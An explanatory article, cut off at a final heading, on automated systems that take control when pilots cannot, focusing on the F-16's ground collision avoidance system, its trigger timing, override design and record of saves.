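# Letting machines act first when people cannot: automated control in extreme conditions and review after the fact

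## Why people lose control, and what it means to let a machine act first

Some vehicles and weapons carry automated systems that can take control without waiting for a person to approve. The moment when a system does this is the take-over. A fighter jet's flight computer can pull the aircraft away from the ground while the pilot is unconscious, and a missile battery can fire at an incoming object before its crew has worked out what the object is. Engineers build these systems for conditions in which people tend to fail, such as extreme acceleration, thin air, or events that are over in seconds. Since nobody approves the action beforehand, much of the judging happens in a review after the fact, when investigators use recorded data to reconstruct what the machine did. The review serves to judge the decision, correct the system or assign responsibility.

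On a training flight over Arizona in May 2016, a foreign student pilot rolled an F-16 into a turn of more than 8 g, which made his body over eight times heavier than normal, and he passed out. The jet's nose dropped while it was still in full afterburner. Jalopnik's *Watch An F-16 Save The Life Of Its Unconscious Pilot* reports that the instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, radioed "recover" as the student passed 12,320 feet, and again two seconds later at 10,800 feet. The instructor was making a third call when the automatic ground collision avoidance system took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The jet levelled out at 4,370 feet.

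The aircraft had lost about 2,000 feet in the two seconds before the take-over. At that rate it had at most nine seconds left, even over ground at sea level. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the US Air Force's own account, puts the margin at under four seconds. The student later described coming round as "I think I'm waking up from my bed", and he took perhaps 30 seconds to bring the aircraft under control, according to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, an article from the US pilots' association.

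So asking for his approval would have killed him. According to the Air Force's account, O'Sullivan saw the jet pull up but did not know whether the student or the machine had done it. He found out from the cockpit recording after landing. When may a machine act without approval, and what does review add afterward?

### Three ways in which human control fails

A person may be incapacitated, or too slow for the event, or awake and quick enough but wrong about what is happening.

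Incapacitation is the best measured way that people lose control, because air forces have spent decades testing volunteers in centrifuges until they faint. In a hard turn, acceleration drives blood from the head towards the abdomen and legs. Less blood returns to the heart, so the heart pumps less, and blood pressure at the brain falls. The body responds by raising the pulse and tightening blood vessels. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From G tolerance to physiological state monitoring* that if the load is too high or comes on too fast, this response is not enough and the brain runs short of oxygen. The result is loss of consciousness from high acceleration, known as G-LOC.

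According to the medical reference StatPearls, people lose side vision at roughly 3.4 to 4.8 g, all vision at 4 to 5.6 g and consciousness at 4.5 to 6.3 g. Inflatable suits and a practised straining technique raise those limits, allowing pilots to fly 8 g turns. Fading vision normally warns pilots that they may pass out, but when g-forces build rapidly, they can lose consciousness without this warning. The student reported that he usually got tunnel vision but had no such warning that day. *The +Gz-induced loss of consciousness curve* (Whinnery and Forster, 2013) reports an average of 9.7 seconds from the start of a rapidly applied load above 5 g to unconsciousness.

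In *The +Gz recovery of consciousness curve*, Whinnery, Forster and Rogers (2014) used video to time 760 episodes of unconsciousness in centrifuges. The episodes lasted 10.4 seconds on average, with a range from 1 to 38. People regained consciousness sooner when the g-load fell faster, but only up to a rate of 1 g per second, beyond which the mean stayed at about 8.3 seconds.

Pilots also cannot fly as soon as they wake up. *Acceleration Induced Loss of Consciousness* (Whinnery and Whinnery, 1988) reviewed 501 episodes in which subjects had to switch off a warning light and a tone as soon as they could. On average, they were unconscious for 11.9 seconds and then confused for another 16, a total of about 28 seconds without purposeful movement. Impairment may begin even before a pilot passes out. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work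 in which performance slipped about 7 seconds before loss of consciousness and stayed impaired for an average of 56 seconds after it. The F-16 student had been unconscious for roughly five seconds when the system acted. An average subject in his place would have needed about 23 more seconds to regain purposeful movement, while the jet was falling about 1,000 feet every second.

G-LOC can also happen even to trained aviators. In *Physical Condition Does Not Affect Gravity-Induced Loss of Consciousness*, 29 of 350 trained South Korean aviators (8.3%) lost consciousness on their first centrifuge run at 9 g, despite wearing G-suits and straining. In a survey cited in a review by Chan and colleagues, 21.6% of 403 British military pilots remembered at least one episode of altered consciousness under acceleration. Lack of oxygen also incapacitates people, and its effects can linger. In a Finnish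 simulator experiment from the same review, pilots still flew worse instrument landings ten minutes after completing the emergency procedure.

Slowness is harder to quantify because it depends on both how much time the event allows and how long the person takes to react. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the US Air Force's mishap reports and compared deaths with flying hours. According to his account in Airman Magazine, most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots were incapacitated or reacted too slowly to avoid the ground, not because of combat or mechanical failure. Mapes was arguing for the collision avoidance system at the time. The published account also doesn't separate slow reactions from incapacitation, so it can't show how common slowness is by itself.

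The time an event allows can also shrink. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, cites an industry tracker of how long attackers take to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw. The mean fell to a month in 2025, and then to a week and to a day in 2026. The time a person needs depends on what they were doing when the alarm went off. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that someone who has been watching a system needs time to switch to controlling it. A designer therefore has to measure how quickly surprised operators respond at the actual task, because reaction times from laboratory subjects who are waiting for the signal will be too short.

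Other people are conscious and have time to act, but do the wrong thing. Pilots in cloud or darkness can lose their sense of which way is up and steer confidently into the ground. Chan and colleagues attribute 20 to 38% of fatal military accidents to such spatial disorientation. It was widespread among the pilots in *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, though none reported any single illusion on more than a quarter of their flights.

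A screen can mislead people as badly as the inner ear can. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), written by the researchers who ran the experiment, describes how 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated their concern about intensive care patients, sometimes with the help of an AI prediction. With the most accurate predictions, they separated emergencies from routine cases 53 to 67% better than without help. With the most misleading ones, they did 96 to 120% worse. A drop of 100% means they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger drop means they rated routine cases as more worrying than emergencies. Nearly all the participants were students, which is a reason for caution about the exact figures. Still, the algorithm failed on cases that nurses working alone found easy.

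This last kind of failure complicates the override, a person's power to cancel the automated action while it is under way. Giving an override to an unconscious pilot does no harm because he won't use it, but a disoriented pilot will use it wrongly. However, the override is also the main defence when the machine is acting on bad information. Several of the worst accidents in this field arose from that conflict.

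### Approving, stopping, and what exactly is automatic

People who write about automated weapons and vehicles usually distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve each action, and a human on the loop, who may stop a system that acts on its own.

Being in the loop and being on the loop can both give a person control in name only. The Cipher Brief article argues that if a person must make the decision, the whole process runs at human speed, and that under pressure approval turns into rubber-stamping. It cites press reporting on Lavender, an Israeli military system that generated lists of targets faster than the officers approving them could check. In such a case the person slows the machine down and catches little beyond obvious errors. For a person on the loop, the power to stop the machine is useful only if they have the time and mental capacity to use it, which an unconscious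 pilot with a cancel button does not.

The loop vocabulary also leaves unclear which part of the job the machine does. An older model used a single scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead grades four functions separately from low to high: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it.

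A ground warning system and a ground take-over system can both automatically read the aircraft's position and compute that it is heading for a hillside, so they may be equally automated in the first two functions. The warning system leaves deciding and acting to the pilot, while the take-over system does those as well. Nearly all the controversy is about automating these last two functions.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the grades mainly by their effect on people (workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill), and secondarily by how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. But the grades don't specify the system's authority, which is how far, how strongly, how often and for how long it may act. An autopilot that may pull up once for a few seconds and one that may push the nose down again and again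 could get the same grade for "acting", even though they are very different for the people on board.

### The moments that automation leaves to people

Handing more work to machines does not simply remove human error. In the classic argument for this, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), who wrote mostly about industrial plants, observed that operators of an automated process still have to watch it and take over when the automation fails. But manual control skills decay without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Under automation, experienced operators gradually become like inexperienced ones, and then have to take over when conditions are at their worst.

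She identified two ironies, which Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes at length. The first is that designers remove the operator because people are unreliable, but designers are people too, and their mistakes become a major source of trouble. The second is that the operator still has to do the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which are an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks, and gets little support for doing them.

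Later work supports Bainbridge's argument. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of published cases, concludes that technology has become faster and more reliable but the ironies remain, though published cases can't establish how widespread they are. Chan and colleagues list complacency and fading manual skill among the risks for pilots of the newest fighters. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page brief from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, states that automation and AI lower people's awareness of the situation and make them worse at taking over. The brief offers no data of its own, but the nursing experiment does. Its participants could not reliably tell when the software was wrong, so they had no cue to take over, a problem Bainbridge did not stress.

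An emergency take-over system reverses the usual arrangement. The pilot does the everyday flying, and so stays in practice, while the machine takes over for the few seconds that a person can't handle. This largely avoids the problems Bainbridge described, but two of her worries still apply. First, the designer's mistakes are now in the system that acts at the most dangerous moment, in every aircraft that carries it. Second, the system has to return control at some point. The F-16 system does this once the jet is on a safe path, which, going by the centrifuge figures, may be well before the pilot can think clearly.

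### A rule for handing over control

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that whether the human should have final authority depends on the context, although designers often say the human must have it. They use probability theory to defend take-overs that the machine initiates. In a simple version of the idea, the machine should take control when the expected harm from human failure exceeds the expected harm from nuisance and missed activations. A nuisance activation is a take-over that was not needed, because an alert person would still have acted in time or there was no danger. A missed activation is a failure to act when the system should have.

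In symbols, let E be the number of emergencies over some period, p the chance that the person fails in one, and L the harm when nobody prevents the disaster. Let m be the share of those human failures that the system misses as well, n the number of nuisance activations, and c the average harm from each. Handing over is better when

E × p × L > (E × p × m × L) + (n × c)

The following numbers are invented. Pilots face 10 emergencies in 100,000 flight hours and fail in 2 of them. The system misses one in ten of the cases in which the pilot fails. A crash counts as 100 units of harm, and nuisance activations average half a unit each, because most only frighten people and a few injure someone.

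| Invented example, per 100,000 flight hours | 50 nuisance activations | 500 nuisance activations |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the pilot keeps control | 200 | 200 |
| Harm from missed activations | 20 | 20 |
| Harm from nuisance activations | 25 | 250 |
| Total harm if the system may take over | 45 | 270 |
| Better choice | Hand over | Leave control with the pilot |

Nothing about the pilot changed between the columns, and neither did the system's ability to prevent crashes. The answer flips at 360 nuisance activations.

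The conclusion also reverses if nuisance activations do enough harm. A sharp pull-up is unpleasant in empty sky but can cause a collision in close formation. If each nuisance activation did as much harm as the disaster the system is meant to prevent, two of them would be enough to make the machine the worse choice in this example. A weapon that may fire on the wrong aircraft is roughly in that position, which is why the Cipher Brief article calls for separate policies for reversible and irreversible actions. Limiting a system's authority reduces the harm from its mistakes, but a system with too little authority to complete a rescue will fail in more of the cases it was built for.

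The rule treats all harm alike, whoever suffers it, but a pilot who risks a jolt from a machine that may save his own life is in a different moral position from a stranger in another aircraft. The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody knows p, m or n with any confidence before the system enters service. Engineers estimate them from tests, and then somebody has to count the errors that occur in service. Nuisance activations can easily be undercounted, making the machine look better than it is, because they leave only an annoyed pilot and a recording that no one may look at, whereas a missed activation tends to leave wreckage and lead to an investigation. Even a rescue can be ambiguous, as it was for O'Sullivan until he watched the tape.

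### What "AI" covers here

People in this debate use "AI" for two different kinds of software. In a rule-based system, engineers wrote the decision rule, and anyone with access can read it. The F-16 system is rule-based. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and acts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. A learned controller gets its behaviour from data or simulated practice, without anyone writing its decision rule.

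A rule-based system is much easier to review than a learned controller. Given good recordings, an investigator can find the condition that triggered the take-over, question whether it was sensible, and have the engineers change that line. With a learned controller, the investigator can often replay the same inputs and get the same output, but there is no written condition to question. The engineers can retrain the controller, but they must then check that it hasn't become worse in other situations.

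Learned software is still appealing because a program that detected a pilot's approaching G-LOC from heart rate, breathing and brain oxygen might take control before the dive began. Chan and colleagues judge such programs promising in experiments but not ready for safety-critical use, citing small datasets, poor transfer to new conditions, false alarms and output that is hard to explain. Most take-over systems now in service follow written rules, so in the fields where after-the-fact review has a good record, investigators were reviewing software they could read.

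## How the F-16's ground collision system decides to take over

Many times a second, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) calculates what would happen if the jet started an emergency pull-up immediately. When that pull-up would only just clear the ground, the system flies it. The timing is hard to get right because the system must wait long enough to avoid taking control from pilots who were about to pull up anyway, but still act early enough to keep the jet from hitting the ground.

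Engineers first built the system to protect test pilots. Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, traces it to 1984, when an experimental F-16 was tossing bombs automatically in 5-g manoeuvres at 200 feet. The first version treated the Earth as flat, which was good enough over dry lakebeds. A version tested between 1991 and 1993 used a digital terrain map. The Air Force put the system into its operational F-16s in 2014.

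In the meantime it relied on training and cockpit warnings to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft crashes into the ground because the pilot did not notice or could not react. Suplisson cites a 2006 Pentagon finding that the rate of such crashes in US fighters had not changed significantly in 40 years. The Naval Safety Center credits one warning system with a statistically significant drop in these crashes among F/A-18s, but warnings cannot help a pilot who has fainted.

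### From position to pull-up

The computer repeats the whole calculation 12 times a second. It starts by locating the aircraft, using GPS and an inertial navigation system, which tracks movement by measuring accelerations. The designers avoided radar for this job because mapping the ground with a radar beam shows an enemy where the fighter is.

Next, the computer predicts the path the jet would take in an escape manoeuvre, not its current course. A jet flying straight at a mountain is not yet in danger if it still has plenty of room to pull up.

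The software then looks up the height of the ground ahead in a stored map. The map comes from a radar survey that the Space Shuttle Endeavour made in February 2000 and gives a height roughly every 90 metres. Older military maps combined data from different decades and had vertical errors of hundreds of feet, in some places over a thousand. The Shuttle's radar often measured the height of treetops and buildings instead of bare earth, which is useful here because flying into a forest is just as deadly as hitting the ground. However, the map can't show towers built since the survey.

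To save computing time, the software takes a fan-shaped area around the predicted path, divides it into bands by distance, and keeps only the highest point in each band. This reduces the three-dimensional landscape to a side view, which doesn't show whether high ground is straight ahead or off to one side. In early flight tests, the software treated points on canyon walls as if they lay across the jet's path, so pilots could not fly as low in the canyon as they wanted. The engineers added a check that detects deliberate low flying and narrows the fan. According to Suplisson, this reduced both the nuisance activations and the protection.

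The computer lays the predicted path over the side view of the terrain and adds a safety buffer above the ground. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details*, which documents an open-source version for light aircraft, lists what such a buffer has to cover: errors in the aircraft's position, the predicted path and the map, plus the height lost while the computer is working. The buffer in that version is a couple of hundred feet.

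If the path enters the buffer, the system takes over. Two chevrons slide in from the sides of the pilot's head-up display and meet to form an X, and a loud tone sounds. The jet rolls until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g. If it is banked by 90 degrees or less, it rolls and pulls at the same time. If it is banked further than that, it rolls first, because pulling while inverted would bring it closer to the ground. At low speeds the wings can't produce 5 g, but the system still offers protection when as little as 2 g is available. Once the jet is clear of the terrain, the computer returns control to the pilot.

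Airman Magazine says the system prompts the pilot before it acts. Suplisson explains that in the F-16 this prompt comes from a separate, older warning system. Sweden's Gripen fighter, whose makers took part in the flight tests of the late 1990s, has the warning built in. Its pilot sees arrows and hears a command to pull up about 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before the computer would take over.

### Why avoiding the ground ranks last

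The system was built to avoid ground collisions, but its designers ranked that third among its requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere." According to the Air Force's definitions in Airman Magazine, the first requirement means the system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or endanger either. The second means it must not disrupt pilots as they fly low, drop weapons, dogfight and fly in close formation.

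This ranking works as a rule for cases of doubt. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* says that if the system can't establish that a take-over would make things safer, or that there is any real danger, it does nothing. The ranking can't mean that harmlessness matters more than saving lives in every case, because a system that never acted would satisfy the first two requirements perfectly.

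It makes sense to leave the pilot in control when the system is in doubt, because few flights involve an emergency, but the system can make a mistake on any flight. If a faulty sensor reported that an upright jet was upside down, an automatic recovery could roll it over and pull it into the ground, killing a pilot who had been in no danger.

The case for the second requirement depends more on how pilots behave. The same FAA VAIL Project page cites research showing that people turn off automation that keeps getting in their way, and adds that needless pull-ups could distract or disorient a pilot. The previous section's rule for handing over control treated nuisance activations and missed activations as separate harms. Here nuisance activations can cause missed ones, because a system that an irritated pilot has switched off will miss every emergency. A design that put avoiding the ground first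 might therefore save fewer people.

Doing no harm also requires the system to stand down when its information is poor. A program called System Wide Integrity Monitoring checks the navigation data and puts Auto GCAS into standby if the data degrade beyond set tolerances. The light-aircraft version likewise inhibits itself when it can't verify which way up the aircraft is. This protects a healthy pilot from a takeover based on bad data, but a pilot who passes out during standby gets no help. An investigator of such a crash might find that the system had worked as its designers intended, and would then have to question the tolerances they chose.

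### The last second and a half

Engineers measure how close the jet is to the last moment for action by "time available", the time left before the pre-planned pull-up is no longer a safe escape. When it reaches zero, the jet must start pulling up immediately. A system that acted with five seconds available would save nearly every pilot, but pilots would find it a nuisance.

To find a better number, the Air Force flew tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California from January to October 1997. The test pilots triggered the recoveries themselves using the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which flies the same roll and 5-g pull as Auto GCAS in a nose-low jet but does not account for terrain. Each pilot started at a height that felt comfortable, then repeated the same dive, triggering the recovery lower each time until they were unwilling to continue. After every recovery they rated their anxiety.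 Based on these ratings, the threshold between a nuisance and an acceptable rescue was 1.5 seconds of time available, and the engineers designed the F-16 system to act only after the jet has passed that threshold.

The limit is a measurement of when alert pilots get nervous. This is a suitable basis for the system because what counts as a nuisance activation depends on when an alert pilot would have acted. But the evidence is limited to several test pilots in one type of aircraft. Suplisson notes that nobody knows the equivalent figure for military transports, tankers or bombers, and that each would need its own tests.

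Because the limit is in seconds, the height it represents depends on the speed and angle of the dive. A jet descending at 5 degrees and 450 knots loses only about 100 feet in 1.5 seconds, while one in a steep, fast dive loses more than 1,000. A small map error matters much more in the shallow descent, which is one reason for the separate buffer above the terrain.

Automation also makes such a late trigger possible. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to hear it, understand it and move the stick, so some warnings will go to pilots who are already responding to the danger. A 1993 test report that Suplisson quotes found that an automatic recovery could start later because it did not have to allow for the pilot's reaction time, and that this delay helped to prevent nuisance activations.

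A near-accident in 1995 shows how much reaction time can matter. An undetected failure made the experimental F-16's automated bombing system start a 5-g barrel roll towards the ground from 500 feet. Auto GCAS took over at 420 feet and about 460 knots, with the jet banked at 115 degrees, and the aircraft levelled out 290 feet above the ground. The pilot was awake and reacted only half a second after the computer. Analysts later calculated that with this delay the jet would have lost another 475 feet, putting the bottom of his recovery 185 feet underground.

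The last big test campaign ran from 2007 to 2010 on a production F-16. The system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights totaling 141 hours, and Airman Magazine reports that none failed. That is about 12 recoveries an hour, so the pilots must have been triggering them deliberately. If the recoveries count as independent trials, the true failure rate under similar conditions is probably below 0.2%. The team also sorted past F-16 ground-collision accidents into nine categories and flew 48 tests across them. They concluded that the system would have saved the pilot and aircraft in 98% of those accidents.

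The campaign also concluded that the system operated without nuisance activations, which was a little too generous. *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016), a retired F-16 pilot's article based on interviews with other pilots, quotes a member of an Air Force test squadron who counted three in 1,000 hours of the squadron's flying. That rate would produce 300 in 100,000 hours, close to the 360 at which the invented example in the previous section tipped against handing over control. But the example counted each nuisance activation as half a percent as bad as a crash, whereas the pilots Jaros interviewed describe them as a minor irritation. The same test pilot said that the system also acts during gunnery runs if the pilot comes in too slow and shallow or too fast and steep. Those activations are nuisances only if the pilot would have pulled up in time, which is not always easy to tell afterwards.

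### The 2016 dive in numbers

We can check the timing with simple physics, using the unconscious student's dive over Arizona. The system took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) gives the dive angle as 55 degrees.

At 652 knots, the jet was traveling about 1,100 feet per second. In a 55-degree dive, 82% of that speed is downward, so the jet was losing about 900 feet of altitude every second. In 1.5 seconds it would lose about 1,350 feet.

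The pull-up takes a bit more work. The wings pull with five times the jet's weight, and gravity cancels part of that, so the path curves upward at a rate of g(n − cos γ)/V. Meanwhile the jet descends at V sin γ. Dividing the second by the first and adding up over the whole turn, from the dive angle to level flight, gives

height lost = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

where V is the speed, g is 32.2 feet per second squared, n is the load in g (here 5), γ is the dive angle and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that the speed stays constant and that the jet is already upright and pulling the full 5 g. For the student's dive it gives about 3,810 feet.

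The published accounts don't specify whether the 652 knots is the speed the pilot saw or the true speed, which is usually higher at that height. The jet also fell about 2,000 feet in the last two seconds before the take-over, which is closer to 1,000 feet per second. The table therefore shows the dive calculated both ways.

| | 652 knots as true speed | Speed inferred from the last two seconds |
|---|---|---|
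| Rate of descent | 900 ft per second | 1,000 ft per second |
| Height lost in 1.5 seconds | 1,350 ft | 1,500 ft |
| Height lost in a 5-g pull-up | 3,810 ft | 4,690 ft |
| Sum of the two | 5,160 ft | 6,190 ft |
| Bottom of the dive if the pull-up starts at 8,760 ft | 4,950 ft | 4,070 ft |
| Bottom of the dive if it starts 1.5 seconds later | 3,600 ft | 2,570 ft |

The jet's lowest reported altitude was about 4,370 feet, between the two estimates for an immediate pull-up. The real jet lost some extra height while it rolled upright and built up to 5 g. It also made up some of that height because the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled on the stick himself. According to Aviation Week's account, reproduced in the forum thread *Auto-GCAS at work*, he briefly reached 9.1 g.

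The sum of the two losses is what the jet would have lost if the system had used up its whole reserve before acting. Even then, the student would probably have lived. The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death* reports a lowest radar altimeter reading of 2,940 feet above the ground. If that reading came at the bottom of the dive, the ground there was about 1,430 feet above sea level, and a pull-up 1.5 seconds later would still have cleared it by 1,100 to 2,200 feet. So the system seems to have acted somewhat earlier than the 1.5-second rule alone suggests. The safety buffer and the use of the highest ground within the fan both make it act earlier, and it must also allow time to roll upright.

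Pulling at 9 g would roughly halve the height loss, by the formula. But the first requirement forbids manoeuvres beyond the pilot's limits, and in the South Korean centrifuge runs one trained aviator in twelve lost consciousness at 9 g.

The system can steer the jet but, as The Aviationist points out, can't move the throttle. That limit did more harm in this dive, because the student's engine stayed in full afterburner and the height needed for a pull-up grows with the square of the speed. At 587 knots, the jet's speed when the instructor made his first call, the same pull-up at the same angle would have taken about 3,090 feet, over 700 feet less. When an unconscious pilot leaves the throttle wide open, each second of waiting adds to the height needed to pull up.

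### How much the pilot may interfere

Pilots wanted final authority over Auto GCAS. The designers of the experimental F-16 began by letting the pilot override the system at any time, according to the Auto GCAS entry in a catalogue of changes in aviation that may bring new hazards, kept by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR.

Testing changed the team's minds. The entry quotes Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked on the system, as saying that even a slight input in the wrong direction would take the jet below its minimum height. In high-g recoveries, a 0.3-second override lost hundreds of feet. The student's dive makes this plausible, since at 900 feet per second a jet would lose 270 feet in 0.3 seconds, even without counting the harm to the manoeuvre itself. A pilot who is waking up confused, or who is sure that the wrong way is up, could easily move the stick for that long.

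The solution was to treat each kind of pilot input differently. The computer locks the pilot out of roll and yaw, so a confused pilot can't tip the jet back over. The pilot can pull harder, up to the aircraft's aerodynamic limits, because once the jet is upright this only takes it away from the ground sooner. To cancel the recovery, the pilot must squeeze a paddle switch at the base of the stick or push the stick forward with 19 pounds of force. An accidental nudge is therefore harmless in most directions.

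That description comes from the test programme, but evidence from the fielded system confirms two parts of it. An F-16 test pilot told Jaros that an unnecessary recovery is "easily paddled off when recognized", so the paddle switch still cancels recoveries. The student's pull during his rescue shows that the fielded jet also accepts extra nose-up input.

 

The system cannot distinguish a disoriented pilot squeezing the override paddle from one who has spotted a real fault. For pilots who realise that they are disoriented, the Air Force also fielded the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which was tested in 1997. When the pilot presses its switch, the computer levels the wings and raises the nose slightly, but the pilot must judge whether terrain is in the way.

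### Slower aircraft need more ways out

A single escape manoeuvre suits a fighter because a fighter climbs extremely well. A loaded transport or a small propeller aircraft might have to start climbing miles before a ridge to clear it, even though it could turn away much later. If a straight climb were its only programmed escape, the system would have to take over as soon as that climb stopped being safe. Nearly every such take-over would be a nuisance activation, because an alert pilot could still see an easy turn.

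The open-source light-aircraft version of the F-16's system predicts three escapes at once, a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It takes no action while any of the three remains safe. When the last safe escape is about to become unsafe, the system flies it, a method its developers call "last man standing". If two are about to become unsafe at the same moment, the system chooses by a fixed order of preference, usually with the straight climb first.

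In 2012, NASA tested a system with three escape maneuvers (left, right and straight ahead) on a small drone, running the software on a smartphone. Suplisson reports 52 valid automatic recoveries, of which 24 went left, 26 went right and only two went straight ahead. The system had no nuisance activations with all three escapes available, but multiple, highly disruptive ones when the team disabled the turns. This difference is consistent with the reasoning, although the sample is small and lost radio links spoiled many of the other test runs.

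Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, compared three-path and five-path versions on a Learjet flying against simulated terrain, and concluded that three paths are enough if all of them include a climb. Suplisson instead had the computer calculate the best escape for each situation, which allowed a later trigger or a gentler manoeuvre than five fixed paths, but Trombetta judged such calculations still too slow to run in flight. Fixed paths are also easier to test beforehand, since engineers know every manoeuvre the aircraft might make.

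NASA has since worked with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Defense Department on software that could bring this protection to existing light aircraft. The software is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simpler monitor takes control from a pilot or a complex program when a safety limit is about to be broken. In March 2025, the FAA published an evaluation, *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*. The researchers built an autopilot to fly the recoveries and simulated over 60,000 conditions. The system protected the aircraft in 98.5% of them.

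The test for nuisance activations used recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, totaling over 3,000 hours, to check whether the system would have taken over. It would have done so needlessly in more than 30% of the flights, especially around airports. That is at least 2,400 flights, or roughly four for every five hours of flying, compared with the three activations in 1,000 hours that the F-16 test squadron counted. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one comes from replayed recordings and the other from a pilot's recollection. The recorded flights were also short, averaging under 25 minutes, so take-offs and landings made up much of the sample. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than two hundredfold.

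This version meets the third requirement in the F-16's ranking but fails the second. The researchers called its protection exceptional but said the system needs further tuning. Tuning it for airports is difficult because a normal landing is also a descent towards the ground, and the system must not interrupt it. Making the system less sensitive near airports would prevent many needless take-overs, but it would also weaken the protection for a pilot who has lost track of the ground while approaching the runway.

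## What the F-16 system's saves and failures show

Major O'Sullivan learned from the cockpit tape that the system had pulled his unconscious student's F-16 out of the May 2016 dive. Before it could call the flight a save, the Air Force also had to judge what would have happened without the system, which no tape could show.

### What counts as a save

That judgement is harder when a pilot wakes up before the jet is safe. In January 2020, an F-16 pilot passed out at 15,800 feet over Nevada, and the system took over about 2,600 feet above the ground. In July, another pilot passed out at 17,000 feet, and the system took over at about 4,000 feet. Both woke during the pull-up and helped to fly it, according to Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*. The Air Force Safety Center still credited the system with saving them, because "their actions alone would not have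 been in time". When the July incident first became public, it wasn't yet clear whether the system had saved the pilot.

The 2016 student also woke during his recovery and pulled on the stick. By the estimates in the previous section, he was about 7,300 feet above the ground when the system acted. Without the system, a 5-g pull-up could have started 2.6 to 3.9 seconds later and still kept him from hitting the ground, and a 9-g pull-up could have started about two seconds later than that. In that time he would have had to wake up, understand that he was diving, roll upright and pull. Centrifuge subjects stayed confused for an average of 16 seconds after waking, so he would almost certainly have been too late. Reviewers can't be much surer than that, because they are judging one pilot by averages from other people.

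Even a pilot who loses consciousness may well survive without the collision system if the aircraft is at a safe height. The Safety Center told Popular Science of eight cases of G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC) in the 2020 fiscal year, in F-16s, trainers, an F-15 and an F-22. Nobody was hurt. The collision system acted in only two cases, and the other six aircraft returned without it taking over.

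Many take-overs are never counted as saves. In an online survey of 142 operational Air Force pilots, about 12% reported that the system had activated on them. That is around 17 pilots, more than the total the system has ever been credited with saving. The survey covered only part of the force, so most take-overs have probably gone uncounted. Some of these must have been nuisance activations, and others may have been real rescues that nobody could prove.

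### The tally and the forecast

The highest published count is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved, from Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*. Lockheed Martin makes the F-16 and helped develop the system, so it has a commercial interest in the number. Tal Galor, who runs the company's Israeli branch, said the system had saved "at least" that many, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

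The laboratory's and the manufacturer's totals probably differ because one of them updated its web page more recently, not because they disagree about any particular flight. Both pages are undated. Lockheed Martin still describes the system's June 2019 arrival on the F-35 as a plan, although its total of 12 must date from after July 2020, when the count was 10.

| Latest save included | F-16s saved | Pilots saved | Source |
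|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 4 | 4 | Airman Magazine |
| July 2020 | 10 | 11 | Air Force Research Laboratory, Popular Science |
| Not dated | 11 | 12 | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Not dated | 12 | 13 | Lockheed Martin, JNS |

The extra pilot is presumably the second person in a two-seat jet.

Before the system entered service, the Air Force planned to equip about 640 aircraft and expected to save 14 F-16s, 10 people and $530 million over the remaining life of the fleet, according to DefenceTalk. The fleet is still flying, and the system has already saved more people than forecast and nearly as many aircraft.

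The forecast's figure for lives saved isn't quite comparable with the tally's, so the forecast may have been less overcautious than it looks. The Air Force worked from historical accident rates and expected fewer deaths than lost aircraft, presumably because some pilots eject. The tally includes everyone aboard a rescued jet as a life saved. At the forecast's ratio of 10 people to 14 aircraft, 12 rescued jets would mean about nine lives saved. That estimate may be too low, since an unconscious pilot can't eject.

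Forecasts vary much more for the next system, which combines ground collision avoidance with a system that steers fighters away from each other. Lockheed Martin projects that it would save 34 aircraft and 25 pilots over 15 years. The Air Force Research Laboratory cites a Pentagon projection of 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040 for the F-16 and F-35. The two projections probably cover different fleets and periods, yet their estimates of the money saved are nearly the same, at $2.3 billion and $2.2 billion, so it would be unwise to rely on either.

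A better test of the existing system would compare how often F-16s hit the ground per flying hour before 2014 with how often equipped F-16s do now. None of the tallies includes flying hours, and the same omission once helped keep the system out of service.

### The missing flying hours

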